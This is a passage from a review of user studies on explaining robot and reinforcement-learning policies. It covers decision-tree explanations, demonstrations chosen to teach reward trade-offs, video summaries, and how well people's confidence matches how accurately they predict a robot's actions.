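The agents in the rescue building followed scripts, so the researchers could check every explanation against the true strategy. The agents studied by Iyer and Anderson had learned their policies, and explanations helped much less there. The experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the smaller benefit to learning alone, but applying the large gains from the rescue building to learned policies is still an extrapolation.

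Scripted agents are also relatively easy to imitate. The decision trees chose the same action as these agents between 83 and 100 per cent of the time. In Pacman and another small game, about reaching a red ball, the trees matched the agent only 78 and 75 per cent of the time, respectively. The system gives an explanation only when the tree and the agent choose the same action, so it explains fewer actions when an agent is harder to imitate. The unexplained actions may well be the unusual ones that people most want explained.

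Even when the tree and the policy choose the same action, the conditions in the tree may not be what led the policy to it, as with the jump in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The researchers concede this but reply that an explanation need only be faithful enough to be useful, since people get by with rough theories about other people, pets and even robots. This is convincing for routine behaviour but less so for a robot in an unfamiliar situation, where the conditions in the tree and whatever drives the policy may lead to different actions. The trees also need their input as a list of facts, such as whether a room contains rubble, so the method can't yet be applied directly to a robot that acts on camera images.

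### Why an explanation of one step may not help with the next

A local explanation lists the factors that mattered for one decision, but other factors may determine the next. In the rescue-building study, researchers tested this by having GPT-4, a 2023 language model, predict the agent's next action from the explanation of its current one. GPT-4 was right 80 to 90 per cent of the time in most kinds of situation, but its accuracy fell to 40 per cent when the current action would complete the agent's goal.

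Suppose the engineer is clearing rubble, and the explanation is that the room contains rubble. This correctly and fully explains the action, but it doesn't indicate where the engineer will go next. If the engineer is instead three rooms away from the rubble, the explanation names a destination that will still apply for the next two moves. An explanation of one decision therefore remains useful for about as long as the agent keeps the same goal. GPT-4 did not have the current map, so a person who can see where the remaining rubble is might do better than 40 per cent, but they would still have to know how the engineer chooses between two piles.

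The structure of a decision tree adds to the problem. In one example from the rescue building, the path behind a single move has 32 conditions, and 18 of them are about where the engineer and the medic are not. One condition is that the engineer is not in room (1, 2). The action at the end of the path is to move into room (1, 2), which makes the condition false, so the next decision follows a different branch. A person who had memorised all 32 conditions would not know what is on that branch.

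The human expert who explained this example ignored most of the list and wrote that the engineer seemed to be looking for rubble, and that room (2, 2) had some. A reader can apply this guess about purpose to the next move, which is probably why people predicted better with the language model's version than with the template, although both started from the same path. But the guess is the part of the explanation that the tree doesn't guarantee. When Zhang and colleagues checked explanations of agents that were exploring first and still had some way to go, 90 per cent identified the strategy correctly, but only 25 per cent named the right destination.

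Knowing an agent's strategy also does not always make its next action predictable. Some of the scripted agents ignored both rubble and victims and walked a fixed route. Given tree-path explanations, GPT-4 recognised this strategy 80 per cent of the time but predicted the next action only 40 per cent of the time. Given raw samples, it predicted over 60 per cent of the actions without working out the reason for them. It had detected that the agents mostly moved north and south, which is enough to predict their actions as long as they keep doing so.

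The opposite inference, from single actions to a goal, is also difficult. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) reports a Ms. Pacman experiment in which explanations that focused on the next action were the least helpful for identifying the agent's goal.

An explanation can cover more than one decision if it describes the conditions for an action across many runs. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) do this in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* for teams of agents with learned policies, where each agent sees only its own surroundings. Their program simulates many runs and records which tasks the agents completed, and in what order. It then searches for the shortest set of conditions that separates the points at which a given task was completed from the rest. A user who asks when agents 2 and 4 do task C might learn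 that task A must come first and that task B may have to. The program uses "may" when it can't tell the order from the runs, because the agents share no clock. It can also explain why the agents have not done a task, by finding which of the usual conditions is missing.

In two user studies by Boggess and colleagues, people answered questions about the agents significantly better with these explanations, and with a related summary of the whole policy, than with an older explanation method. The studies didn't include a comparison with no explanation, so they don't show how much people gained over simply watching the agents. The explanations also depend on a list of relevant conditions that someone who knows the task has to supply. If the agents respond to something that isn't on the list, the explanation will omit it, however many runs are simulated.

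## Experiments that teach people the whole policy

In most experiments on global explanations, people watch example runs and then predict what the robot will do somewhere new.

### What a run reveals about the reward

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) write in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* that a passenger who knows a self-driving car values safety much more than efficiency can anticipate that it will brake and merge behind another car. The passenger needs only a sense of this trade-off, not the exact numbers. People learn such trade-offs by watching the car, but most driving teaches them little. For example, a car alone on a motorway keeps its lane and speed whether it is cautious or aggressive. Huang and colleagues therefore have the robot show the runs from which a viewer can learn the most.

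The delivery robot illustrates how much one run can reveal. Let each move cost 1 and each patch of mud cost an unknown amount m. (Only the ratio matters, because doubling both costs leaves the best route unchanged.) If the robot always takes the best route, its route can't cost more than any alternative. On the first grid it makes six dry moves instead of four moves that include one patch, so

6 ≤ 4 + m, and therefore m ≥ 2

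For all the viewer knows at this point, mud could still cost 100. On the second grid the dry route takes eight moves, and the robot drives through one patch instead:

4 + m ≤ 8, and therefore m ≤ 4

The same reasoning works for any number of rewards. Write w for the list of reward weights, μ for how often each rewarded or penalised thing happens on the robot's route, and μ′ for the same counts on an alternative route. Then

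w · μ ≥ w · μ′

Each alternative gives one such inequality, and a good set of demonstrations leaves few possible weights.

A viewer who has seen the two mud demonstrations may still predict some routes wrongly. Suppose three patches lie in a row and going round them takes eight extra moves. The true penalty for a patch is 3, so driving through the mud would add 9 and the robot goes round. A viewer who believes the penalty is 2.5 would expect the robot to drive through, and neither demonstration contradicts that belief. Showing this grid as a third demonstration would raise the lower limit on m to 8/3, or about 2.7.

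### Choosing examples for imperfect viewers

A viewer who applied these inequalities perfectly would need very few examples. In Huang and colleagues' driving simulator, one well-chosen run was enough to eliminate every wrong set of weights that they considered. But real people can't tell whether a path is exactly the best one, so Huang and colleagues modelled the viewer's beliefs with Bayes' rule:

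P(w | runs) ∝ P(w) × P(run 1 | w) × P(run 2 | w) × …

For a perfect viewer, P(run | w) is 1 if the run is the best possible under the weights w and 0 otherwise. A more forgiving viewer keeps w as a candidate if the run is close enough to the best one under w. The researchers tried several measures of closeness, based on the reward, the distance between the two paths on the road, or the type of manoeuvre.

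Their participants watched a car on a simulated three-lane motorway with one other vehicle. In six new traffic situations, they then picked which of four paths they thought the car would take and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The rating counted as positive if they were right and negative if wrong. The best results came from examples chosen for a viewer who ignores small differences between paths. People who saw these scored significantly higher than those who saw the single example chosen for a perfect viewer (p = 0.025). However, the researchers picked this version because it had done best of five on the same data, which makes the comparison look better than it should.

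A more important comparison is with a group that saw the car in eight random situations, as someone who happened to be around it might. People shown the chosen examples did not do significantly better than this group (p = 0.23). The researchers found a likely reason in the mistakes. People who had seen the car cut in ahead of another vehicle, but never merge behind one, tended to think it always cut in. They did worse on merging behind than people who had seen neither manoeuvre.

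Huang and colleagues then added examples until every type of manoeuvre had appeared, and tested this version on new participants. It beat the random examples, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Random examples that covered every manoeuvre did not significantly beat ordinary random ones (p = 0.159). The test situations were new, but they called for the same types of manoeuvre that the successful group had seen. The score also combines accuracy with confidence, so part of the gain could come from people being surer of answers they would have given anyway.

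### Choosing examples by what people will get wrong

The inequality from the second mud grid depends on the viewer thinking of the eight-move detour, which someone who has just seen the robot avoid mud probably will. The standard method compares the robot's route with less natural alternatives, which make one different move and then continue as well as possible. Such a route might avoid a patch of mud and later drive through it, which no robot with consistent rewards would do.

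Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the viewer's likely wrong guesses instead. ("Inverse reinforcement learning" is the technical name for working out rewards from behaviour.) Their program chooses each demonstration in three steps:

1. It samples reward weights that the viewer could still believe in after the demonstrations so far.
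2. For each sample, it works out the route that a robot with those weights would take, which is the route the viewer would expect.
3. It picks the demonstration that differs from these expectations in the most informative way, so that as few possible weights as possible remain.

They tested this with 216 people, using three small grid worlds. Participants knew which features affected the robot's score but not by how much. After watching five to seven demonstrations, they drew the route they expected the robot to take in six new grids.

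| Share of routes predicted correctly | Demonstrations chosen by likely wrong guesses | Demonstrations chosen by the standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Easy grids | 83% | 90% |
| Hard grids | 44% | 37% |

Both differences were statistically significant, but they cancelled out, so there was no significant effect overall. A grid counts as easy if most of the weights a viewer might believe lead to the right route, so the new method helped where people needed a more exact idea of the rewards. The method also took more mental effort. In theory both sets of demonstrations narrowed down the weights equally, so the differences must come from how people learned from them. Lee and colleagues suspect the first few demonstrations surprised people too much.

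If so, it should help to check what people have understood before moving on. Lee and colleagues added such checks in 2024. After each short lesson, the learner predicts a route. Someone who draws a detour of four extra moves round a single patch of mud evidently believes that crossing it is at least as bad as making four extra moves. The program updates its estimate of the learner's beliefs, shows the correct route, and gives another demonstration aimed at that mistake, followed by another test. Tests and corrections continue until the learner gets it right.

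The 206 participants received either this full version, demonstrations alone, or demonstrations with tests and corrections but no extra lessons. The researchers measured regret, the difference in score between the route a person predicted and the robot's best route. Average regret was 43 per cent lower with the full version (0.24) than with demonstrations alone (0.42). Regret with tests but no extra lessons was 0.29, not significantly different from either. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in all three groups, so the full version did not simply give people more material. Most of the benefit came from the harder of two grid worlds, in which the robot can pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for later moves. Regret there fell from 0.62 to 0.33. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ between the groups.

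This is the clearest improvement in prediction among the experiments on teaching by demonstration, with two reservations. First, people drew routes in the final test, which the full group had practised and the demonstration-only group had not. Second, regret measures how much worse the predicted route scores than the robot's own, which is not always what matters to a bystander. Someone who expects the delivery robot to drive straight through the first patch has a regret of only 1, because the routes score −7 and −6, but may well be standing in the robot's way.

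### How people generalise from examples

Teaching methods that work in classrooms don't necessarily help people learn a robot's policy. Pupils often remember more if they explain their reasoning or correct someone else's mistake, so Narayan added both to the 2024 lessons. One group only predicted the robot's routes, a second also explained each prediction in writing, and a third explained and corrected wrong routes taken from common mistakes in the earlier experiment. Thirty-nine people took part, and 30 returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later.

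Neither technique significantly affected how many routes people predicted correctly, either immediately (p = 0.53) or after the delay (p = 0.87). There was no significant effect on regret either. The choice of grid world did have a significant effect on the immediate test, where people did better in the delivery world than in the skateboard world. Narayan nevertheless suggests that the two techniques improve retention, because the groups that used them improved slightly between the tests while the other group got slightly worse. These changes were not significant, and the largest drop in regret was in a group of 13 from which only eight people returned. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, and Narayan estimates that it would have needed at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

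The written explanations also showed how people made their predictions. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and costs, and this group generally predicted best. One wrote that a detour to a charging square was not worth the extra distance. Two others mostly copied what they had seen in the demonstrations.

An earlier and larger experiment found a similar difference. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) showed 147 people samples of an agent's behaviour and asked what it would do in nine other situations. In a world of coloured tiles, the 20 participants who described working out the agent's goals were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the 11 who described copying similar cases. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. But the groups were small, and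 people chose their own approach, so those who worked out the agent's goals may already have been better at the task.

Reasoning about rewards isn't always practical, though. In Lage and colleagues' other task, a learned policy chose combinations of two drugs for simulated patients based on six blood measurements. With the medical names disguised, 78 per cent of participants copied the most similar case, and only one reported reasoning about the purpose of the treatment. Participants correctly predicted 45 per cent of the policy's choices when the program had picked examples for people who copy, but 33 per cent when it had picked them for people who infer rewards. People who can't work out how actions lead to results may need examples that cover many cases more than they need examples that identify the reward.

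### Robots that have not learned perfectly

In the driving and grid-world lessons, researchers set the rewards by hand and a program computed the best behaviour. The inequalities above depend on the behaviour being the best possible. A robot early in Q-learning, whose estimates don't yet account for later moves, might take a detour of four extra moves on the second grid, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the penalty for mud is at least 4. There may also be no set of weights that accounts for everything a partly trained robot does.

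Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, tested how well people could predict policies that sometimes failed. Each of 26 participants taught a simulated robot to reach a goal on a grid by steering it there. After every round of teaching, one group saw five runs of what their robot had learned, with successes and failures shown in proportion to how often they occurred. The other group saw no runs until the end. After the first round, people who had seen the runs predicted an average of 2.3 of 5 moves correctly, against 1.5 in the other group. They also correctly predicted which goal, if any, the robot would reach in 3.3 of 5 cases, against 1.9. They were still ahead at the end of the teaching, although they did not report understanding the robot any better.

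The later difference is harder to interpret because the runs also made people better teachers. Every robot taught by someone who saw the runs eventually learned to reach a goal from anywhere on the grid, and such a robot is easier to predict than one that sometimes gets stuck. The early difference is better evidence that watching a learned policy helps people predict it. But the early difference doesn't show that choosing the runs carefully helped, because the comparison group saw no runs.

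### Videos of important moments

Another way to choose examples is to ask the agent's own estimates which decisions mattered, without assuming that its behaviour is optimal. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, do this for video summaries. Their program records the agent at work and scores each situation s by the difference between its best and worst options:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

It then makes a video from the highest-scoring moments. The example in *I Don't Think So* (2021) is a car reaching its motorway exit, where driving on would mean a long detour.

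A moment can be important in this sense without revealing much about the rewards. The exit clip shows that the car's goal is to leave the motorway, but not how it would choose between a faster road and a shorter one. Viewers learn more about such trade-offs when two options are almost equally good, as in the first mud grid, where the two routes differ by a single point. A video of important moments can easily leave out such close decisions.

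These videos are better suited to judging how capable an agent is. Amir and Amir tested this, and people judged capability better with their summaries than with the baseline ones. A variant that avoided showing similar situations worked even better. Variety matters for the same reason as in the driving study. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that people who saw only an agent's good moments, or only its bad ones, could form wrong expectations of its performance. Newer research still uses HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline. *From Actions to Words* (2025) compared it with written summaries and had people match a summary to a video of the agent it described. This is easier than predicting behaviour, because people can see the behaviour they have to recognise.

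Researchers have also combined important moments with the reward bars used to explain single decisions. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 127 people judged the priorities of trained driving agents and 159 judged those of trained Pacman agents. Everyone saw either important moments or randomly picked ones, which separates the effect of selecting moments from the effect of watching the agent. Without the bars, important moments helped people in Pacman but made no significant difference in driving. With the bars, they may have helped only when an agent's priorities were close. One such driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People ranked its priorities correctly 55 per cent of the time with bars on important moments and 44 per cent with bars on random ones, a difference well within the margin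 of error.

The Pacman agents also show why knowing a learned agent's rewards may not be enough to tell what it prefers. An ordinary pill earned fewer points than anything else the agent could eat, but there were so many of them that an agent with no special weighting concentrated on them. The researchers had to watch several full games and inspect the agents' estimates before they could say what each agent preferred.

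### Writing out the whole policy

Researchers can also give people the policy as a set of rules instead of showing them runs. A complete explanation lists what the robot does in every situation, while a contrastive explanation describes only where the policy differs from one the reader already knows. Model reconciliation similarly leaves out what the person already knows.

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, found that this brevity has a drawback. Their participants first memorised the policy of a character called Alice, who moves up in the lower half of a maze and down in the upper half, and stays put if something blocks the way. They then used decision trees to predict the moves of other characters. Some trees gave the action in every case, while others sometimes gave "same as Alice". Small trees had four or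 five possible outcomes and large ones had nine or ten.

People made predictions significantly faster with complete trees of either size than with large contrastive trees. They found small complete trees easier to use than contrastive trees of either size. Small contrastive trees had no significant advantage, even over large complete ones. Accuracy ranged from 72 to 92 per cent, with no significant differences.

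As with *ReShap*, the rules stayed on the screen, so people didn't have to remember them. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 people they recruited for failing the practice questions twice, which suggests that even a small tree is hard for the general public to follow. The policies were randomly generated rules that a tree could reproduce almost perfectly. A learned policy might need a far larger tree, and Narayanan and colleagues think contrastive explanations could be more useful in that case.

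### Is watching a robot the same as getting an explanation?

One can fairly object that a demonstration isn't an explanation, only practice at watching the robot. A video of the delivery robot going round the mud shows what it does but not why. Some of the researchers agree. Lage and colleagues call their summaries a non-causal description of behaviour, and Sequeira and Gervasio say in a footnote that their videos are not explanations, although they help people interpret what an agent does.

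The objection is stronger for some viewers than for others. A viewer who concludes from two trips that the robot treats crossing mud as being as bad as two to four extra moves has learned a reason for its behaviour, and can apply it to a grid that looks nothing like the ones in the demonstrations. A viewer who only remembers that the robot turned left at a brown square has had practice but hasn't learned a reason. Both will predict correctly on a similar grid, so a good test needs grids where copying the most similar example gives the wrong answer.

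Such an experiment also needs the right control groups. For example, three groups could watch the same number of runs, of the same length. One group sees random runs, another sees carefully chosen runs, and the third sees the random runs and also reads that a patch of mud carries the same penalty for the robot as three moves. If the sentence improves predictions on new grids, an explanation adds something to watching alone. If the chosen runs help just as much, they can replace an explanation. Where the lessons include tests, every group should take the same number, so that practice at answering isn't mistaken for understanding.

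Huang and colleagues came closest with their eight random situations, and found only a small advantage for chosen examples. The experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Narayan had no group that watched random runs, so some of what people learned may have come simply from seeing the robot move. None of these experiments included a group that read the reason in words. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan which suggests that people understand a policy better when demonstrations accompany the numerical rewards. If that also holds for robots with learned policies, an owner's manual would need both the rewards and demonstrations.

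## The feeling of understanding compared with tested understanding

People don't always notice when they have come to understand a robot better. Lee and colleagues designed lessons with tests, and Gu and colleagues showed runs to people teaching a robot. Both methods improved people's predictions without raising their ratings of their own understanding. The opposite mistake, feeling sure but predicting badly, is more dangerous near a robot. Researchers have to measure how sure people feel and how well they predict, in the same people, to find out how common this mistake is.

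### Naming an agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues trained four neural networks to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. The first agent gained a point for each dot it ate, and the second gained a point for each energy pill it ate and each ghost it caught. The third gained half a point for each time step it survived. The fourth lost half a point for each time step it survived, so it learned to get itself killed quickly.

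The 100 participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and picked that agent's goal from the list of four. Everyone answered four questions with each of these explanations:

- a video of the agent making a similar decision during its training and carrying on from there
- a forecast, in words and a chart, of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps
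- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a saliency map for the next action

Participants rated their confidence after each answer. After each set of four, they rated how well the explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal. In the table, an answer counts as confident if the participant marked it "confident" or "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
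|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar decision | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Towers and colleagues found no correlation between rated understanding and accuracy for any of the explanations. Random guessing would give 25 per cent accuracy. People felt they understood the next-action sentences almost as well as the videos, but they were right far less often with the sentences. They gave the reward forecasts the lowest ratings for understanding, although the forecasts came second for accuracy.

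People's confidence in an answer predicted its accuracy only with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones. With the next-action sentences, 21 per cent of "very confident" answers were right, but there were only 48 of them, too few to show that the most confident people really did worse than chance. Designers therefore can't test an explanation by asking people how sure they are, because confidence tracks accuracy only if the explanation already works.

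The averages also make the reward forecasts look more helpful than they were. About half the time, people correctly identified the agent that was trying to die, but their accuracy on the other three was close to chance. Only that agent's forecasts showed negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus signs alone. Even with the videos, accuracy varied from 69 per cent for the agent that hunted pills and ghosts to about 40 per cent for the one that ate dots, which people often mistook for the hunter.

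With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. Towers and colleagues suggest that people can infer a goal from such a map only if the objects they think matter for that goal are the ones that matter to the network. A viewer who sees the dots light up will probably conclude that the agent's goal is to eat them, but the network may respond to dots for another reason. For the agent whose goal was to die, 37 of 100 answers were "eat dots", and no other goal got more than 25. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence that the errors were systematic is weaker than it appears. If everyone had guessed at random, the most popular answer would still have been wrong for all four agents about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32).

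A bigger flaw in the design is that every group received explanations. People who saw only the game screen might do better than 25 per cent, or might do worse because it wouldn't occur to them that an agent's goal could be to die. The videos may also have helped just by showing the agent playing. Someone who correctly picks "survive" as the goal may still be unable to predict which way Ms. Pacman will turn.

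### The format people like and the format that helps

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, did test prediction. Their 231 participants watched a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane motorway:

1. They saw a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed.
2. They watched four eight-second clips, chose what the car would do next from five options, and rated their confidence.
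3. They did the same tasks again with an explanation of the car's policy. Each person received one of four formats: a decision tree, a paragraph that a template had generated from the tree, a simplified and indented version of that paragraph, or a short program of if-else rules.
4. They filled in a questionnaire about usefulness, ease of use and trust.

All four formats described the policy exactly and completely, so any difference between them had to come from the presentation. The researchers combined accuracy and confidence into one score:

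score = Σ c(after) δ(after) − Σ c(before) δ(before)

Each sum runs over the four clips. δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who was wrong with confidence 0.6 before the explanation and right with confidence 0.8 after it gains 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 on that clip. Someone who gives the same wrong answer both times but becomes more confident, going from 0.6 to 0.8, loses 0.2, so the score falls when an explanation only makes people more confident in a wrong prediction.

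People who had the tree predicted best. They got an estimated 1.3 more of the four clips right than people with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than people with the original paragraph. The tree and the program both led to higher combined scores than the simplified text, yet people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than either. Trust did not differ significantly between the formats. The questionnaire may have widened the mismatch, since it asked whether "this explainable agent" would be useful, and someone could answer that about the car rather than the explanation.

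The simplified text did relatively better among people with little computer science experience. But only 46 of the 231 participants reported having any, so the tree could hardly have done better overall if novices had predicted much better with text. The tree's lead was more likely just smaller among novices. People who had seen the car crash in the opening video had a less favourable attitude to the system but predicted its moves no worse.

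The researchers picked this policy from a collection of 200 that people had specified for the car, so it was not learned. The tree checks at most three conditions before it reaches an action. As with the small trees that Narayanan and colleagues tested, the advantage may not carry over to a learned policy.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists have studied a similar mismatch since 2002, when Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing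 the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) describes three experiments in which people who had explained one thing also reported knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. This casts doubt on the usual interpretation, that people who try to explain something, such as a zip, discover the gaps in their knowledge of it. A fall in someone's ratings of their own understanding may therefore reflect a general loss of confidence, and it doesn't identify what they have misunderstood.

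The illusion also concerns mechanisms, which a bystander may not need to understand. Most people can't explain how a zip works but can predict what it will do when they pull it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that overconfidence may come from confusing knowledge of how to operate a device with knowledge of how its parts produce its behaviour. For a robot, the important question is whether people also overestimate how well they can predict what it will do.

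Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who were shown explanations of a model trained to estimate the risk that a borrower would default on a loan. Their study included a prediction test. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests. Each cell contained a fact about a request, and its colour showed how much that fact had raised or lowered the estimate according to SHAP, one of the attribution methods covered by Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. Participants could also load other requests and invent their own. Forty people took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 took part alone online.

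| Average self-rating (1 to 7) | With moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing estimates without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 for guessing. That is a small improvement for people who placed themselves above the middle of the scale, and some of it may come from ordinary ideas about who repays loans, since nobody took the test without having seen explanations. (The scoring was strict. In six of the questions, people had to pick the right one of five risk bands, and a neighbouring band counted as wrong.)

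Seeing the test results lowered people's ratings of their own understanding, but taking the test did not lower them in either group. The online participants' final ratings were lower than those they gave before seeing any explanation. Writing a description lowered ratings significantly only in the moderated group, who also spent much longer exploring the table. So people who study an explanation quickly and on their own, as most owners of a household robot probably would, may not find out that they have misunderstood it until the robot does something they didn't expect.

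### What people want explained

People tend to ask for an explanation after the robot has surprised them. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, described unexpected actions by a kitchen robot to 33 people. In one case, the robot had to put used cups in the dishwasher but went to open the dishwasher first, even though the cups were closer. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that a person wanted an explanation by 3.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). A robot that explains itself only on request will therefore often do so too late, because someone who is confident but wrong about what it will do has no reason to ask until it has surprised them.

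Participants also rated six possible explanations of each action. They preferred those that gave the key circumstances (4.38 out of 5), such as the robot being unable to open the dishwasher with its hands full. Explanations that gave only the action or the overall goal scored about 1.5. A person could use the circumstances to predict that the robot will fetch the cups first if the dishwasher is already open, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether participants could make such predictions.

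Why-questions are only a small part of what people want to know, though most research on explainable robots is about them. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions. Only 9.8 per cent asked why the robot had done something, while 21.4 per cent asked for details of what it had done, such as which ingredients went into a salad. Participants also rated the importance of their own questions. Those about potential problems, such as what happens if the robot drops a piece of clothing, had the highest average (4.01 out of 5), and why-questions had the second-lowest (3.58).

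Someone who asks what the robot would do if it dropped something is asking for a prediction, which a counterfactual statement would provide. People seem to value this kind of information most but don't often ask for it. Such questions made up 6.1 per cent of the total, and robot novices asked relatively fewer of them than experienced users did. The categories also overlap, as when one person asked why the robot had put the tools where it did "so next time I can find them".

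A robot's appearance may affect how people expect it to explain itself. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), Kopecka and Such showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots and asked how it would explain chores it had done. Even for the most machine-like robot, 64 per cent of the expected explanations implied mental capacities, such as knowing what temperature the user likes, compared with 74 per cent for the most human-like robot. The correlation with human-likeness was weak (0.18), and because the study used one robot at each level of human-likeness, some other feature of the pictures could account for it.

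Kopecka and Such point out that the explanation people expect may not be the one they would prefer or find most useful. It may also be unfaithful to how the robot made its decision. "I wanted to keep the plant healthy" sounds natural, but a network that learned to water plants by copying people may respond only to the time of day.

### Acceptance and misplaced confidence

The feeling of understanding arguably matters in its own right, because people who find a robot baffling may avoid it or switch it off, even if an explanation would have helped them predict it. Some of Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants found the program format discouraging, and one called it "functionally useless". The researchers conclude that designers must balance people's willingness to use an explanation against how much it helps. On this view, ratings like those Angelopoulos and colleagues collected are legitimate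 evidence about acceptance, though poor evidence about prediction.

Confidence also determines whether people act on a correct prediction. Suppose a worker can either wait five seconds for a robot to pass or walk ahead of it, and walking ahead after a wrong guess about its path triggers a safety stop that delays the worker by a minute. If p is the probability that the guess is right, the average delay from walking ahead is 60(1 − p) seconds, which is less than five seconds only if p is above 11/12, or about 92 per cent. A worker who is right 95 per cent of the time but feels only 80 per cent sure will keep waiting, so learning to predict the robot saves them no time.

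The reverse case, in which an explanation raises confidence but not accuracy, is worse. A worker who is right 57 per cent of the time, like the people who gave confident answers about the Ms. Pacman videos, waits and loses five seconds as long as they feel 80 per cent sure. If an explanation makes them feel 95 per cent sure without making them more accurate, they walk ahead and lose an average of 26 seconds. A false feeling of understanding becomes a hazard when it changes what someone does, and the hazard grows with the consequences of being wrong. It may be harmless for a person who only watches the robot.

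*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which over 1,500 people were more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations when they came with explanations, even if the recommendations were wrong. Readers failed to notice invented victims in the rescue-building explanations, which suggests that closer reading may not be enough to prevent this.

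The format of an explanation can make bad advice easier to spot. Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, had 17 people direct a simulated car through a city with the help of a navigation system that gave wrong advice 30 per cent of the time. The explanations for wrong advice contained an irrelevant reason, such as the radio station, and participants knew to look for this. They accepted significantly less wrong advice with sentences than with saliency maps, and on average they also liked sentences best. However, several participants did worst with the format they preferred.

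It may be safer to build people's confidence by having them predict what the robot will do, then showing them how they did, before they work beside it. In Chromik and colleagues' experiments, 85 per cent of the moderated participants and 69 per cent of those online agreed that the whole procedure had helped them judge their own understanding.

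## Experiments with robots that explain themselves to partners and passers-by

Most studies of robots that explain themselves have taken place under controlled conditions, often with explanations that the researchers selected by hand. People who sign up for an online experiment have agreed to pay attention to explanations, whereas people crossing a lobby are usually on their way somewhere else. *What Would I Do If...?* describes an experiment in which Love, Andriella and Alenyà left a robot unsupervised in the entrance hall of a university building for four days. The robot greeted people, told those who came over why it had greeted them, and asked them to predict what it would do if the scene were slightly different.

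### Greeting people in an entrance hall

The robot used hand-written rules to choose whom to greet. It estimated the pose of each person in view from its camera image, then calculated its confidence in that estimate and an engagement value based on how close the person was and whether they were looking at the robot. It multiplied these two numbers and waved at the person with the highest result if that result was above a threshold. Otherwise it greeted nobody in particular.

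A separate program generated the explanations from a causal model, a diagram of which quantities affect which others. In this model, distance and gaze affect engagement, and engagement and pose confidence affect the decision. The program tried different values for one quantity at a time, worked out the effects further along the diagram, and looked for a threshold at which the decision would change.

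In an example with invented numbers, person A has a pose confidence of 0.9 and an engagement value of 0.8, which multiply to 0.72. Person B has 0.8 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.40. The threshold for waving is 0.3, and the robot waves at A because A's result is higher. If A's engagement fell below about 0.44, A's result would drop below 0.40 and the robot would wave at B instead. The program can therefore explain that the robot chose A because A was engaged enough, and add the counterfactual that it would otherwise have chosen B. But B would also have won with an engagement value above 0.9, so "because B was not engaged enough" is an equally valid explanation. When the program found several explanations, it picked one at random, and a template put it into words.

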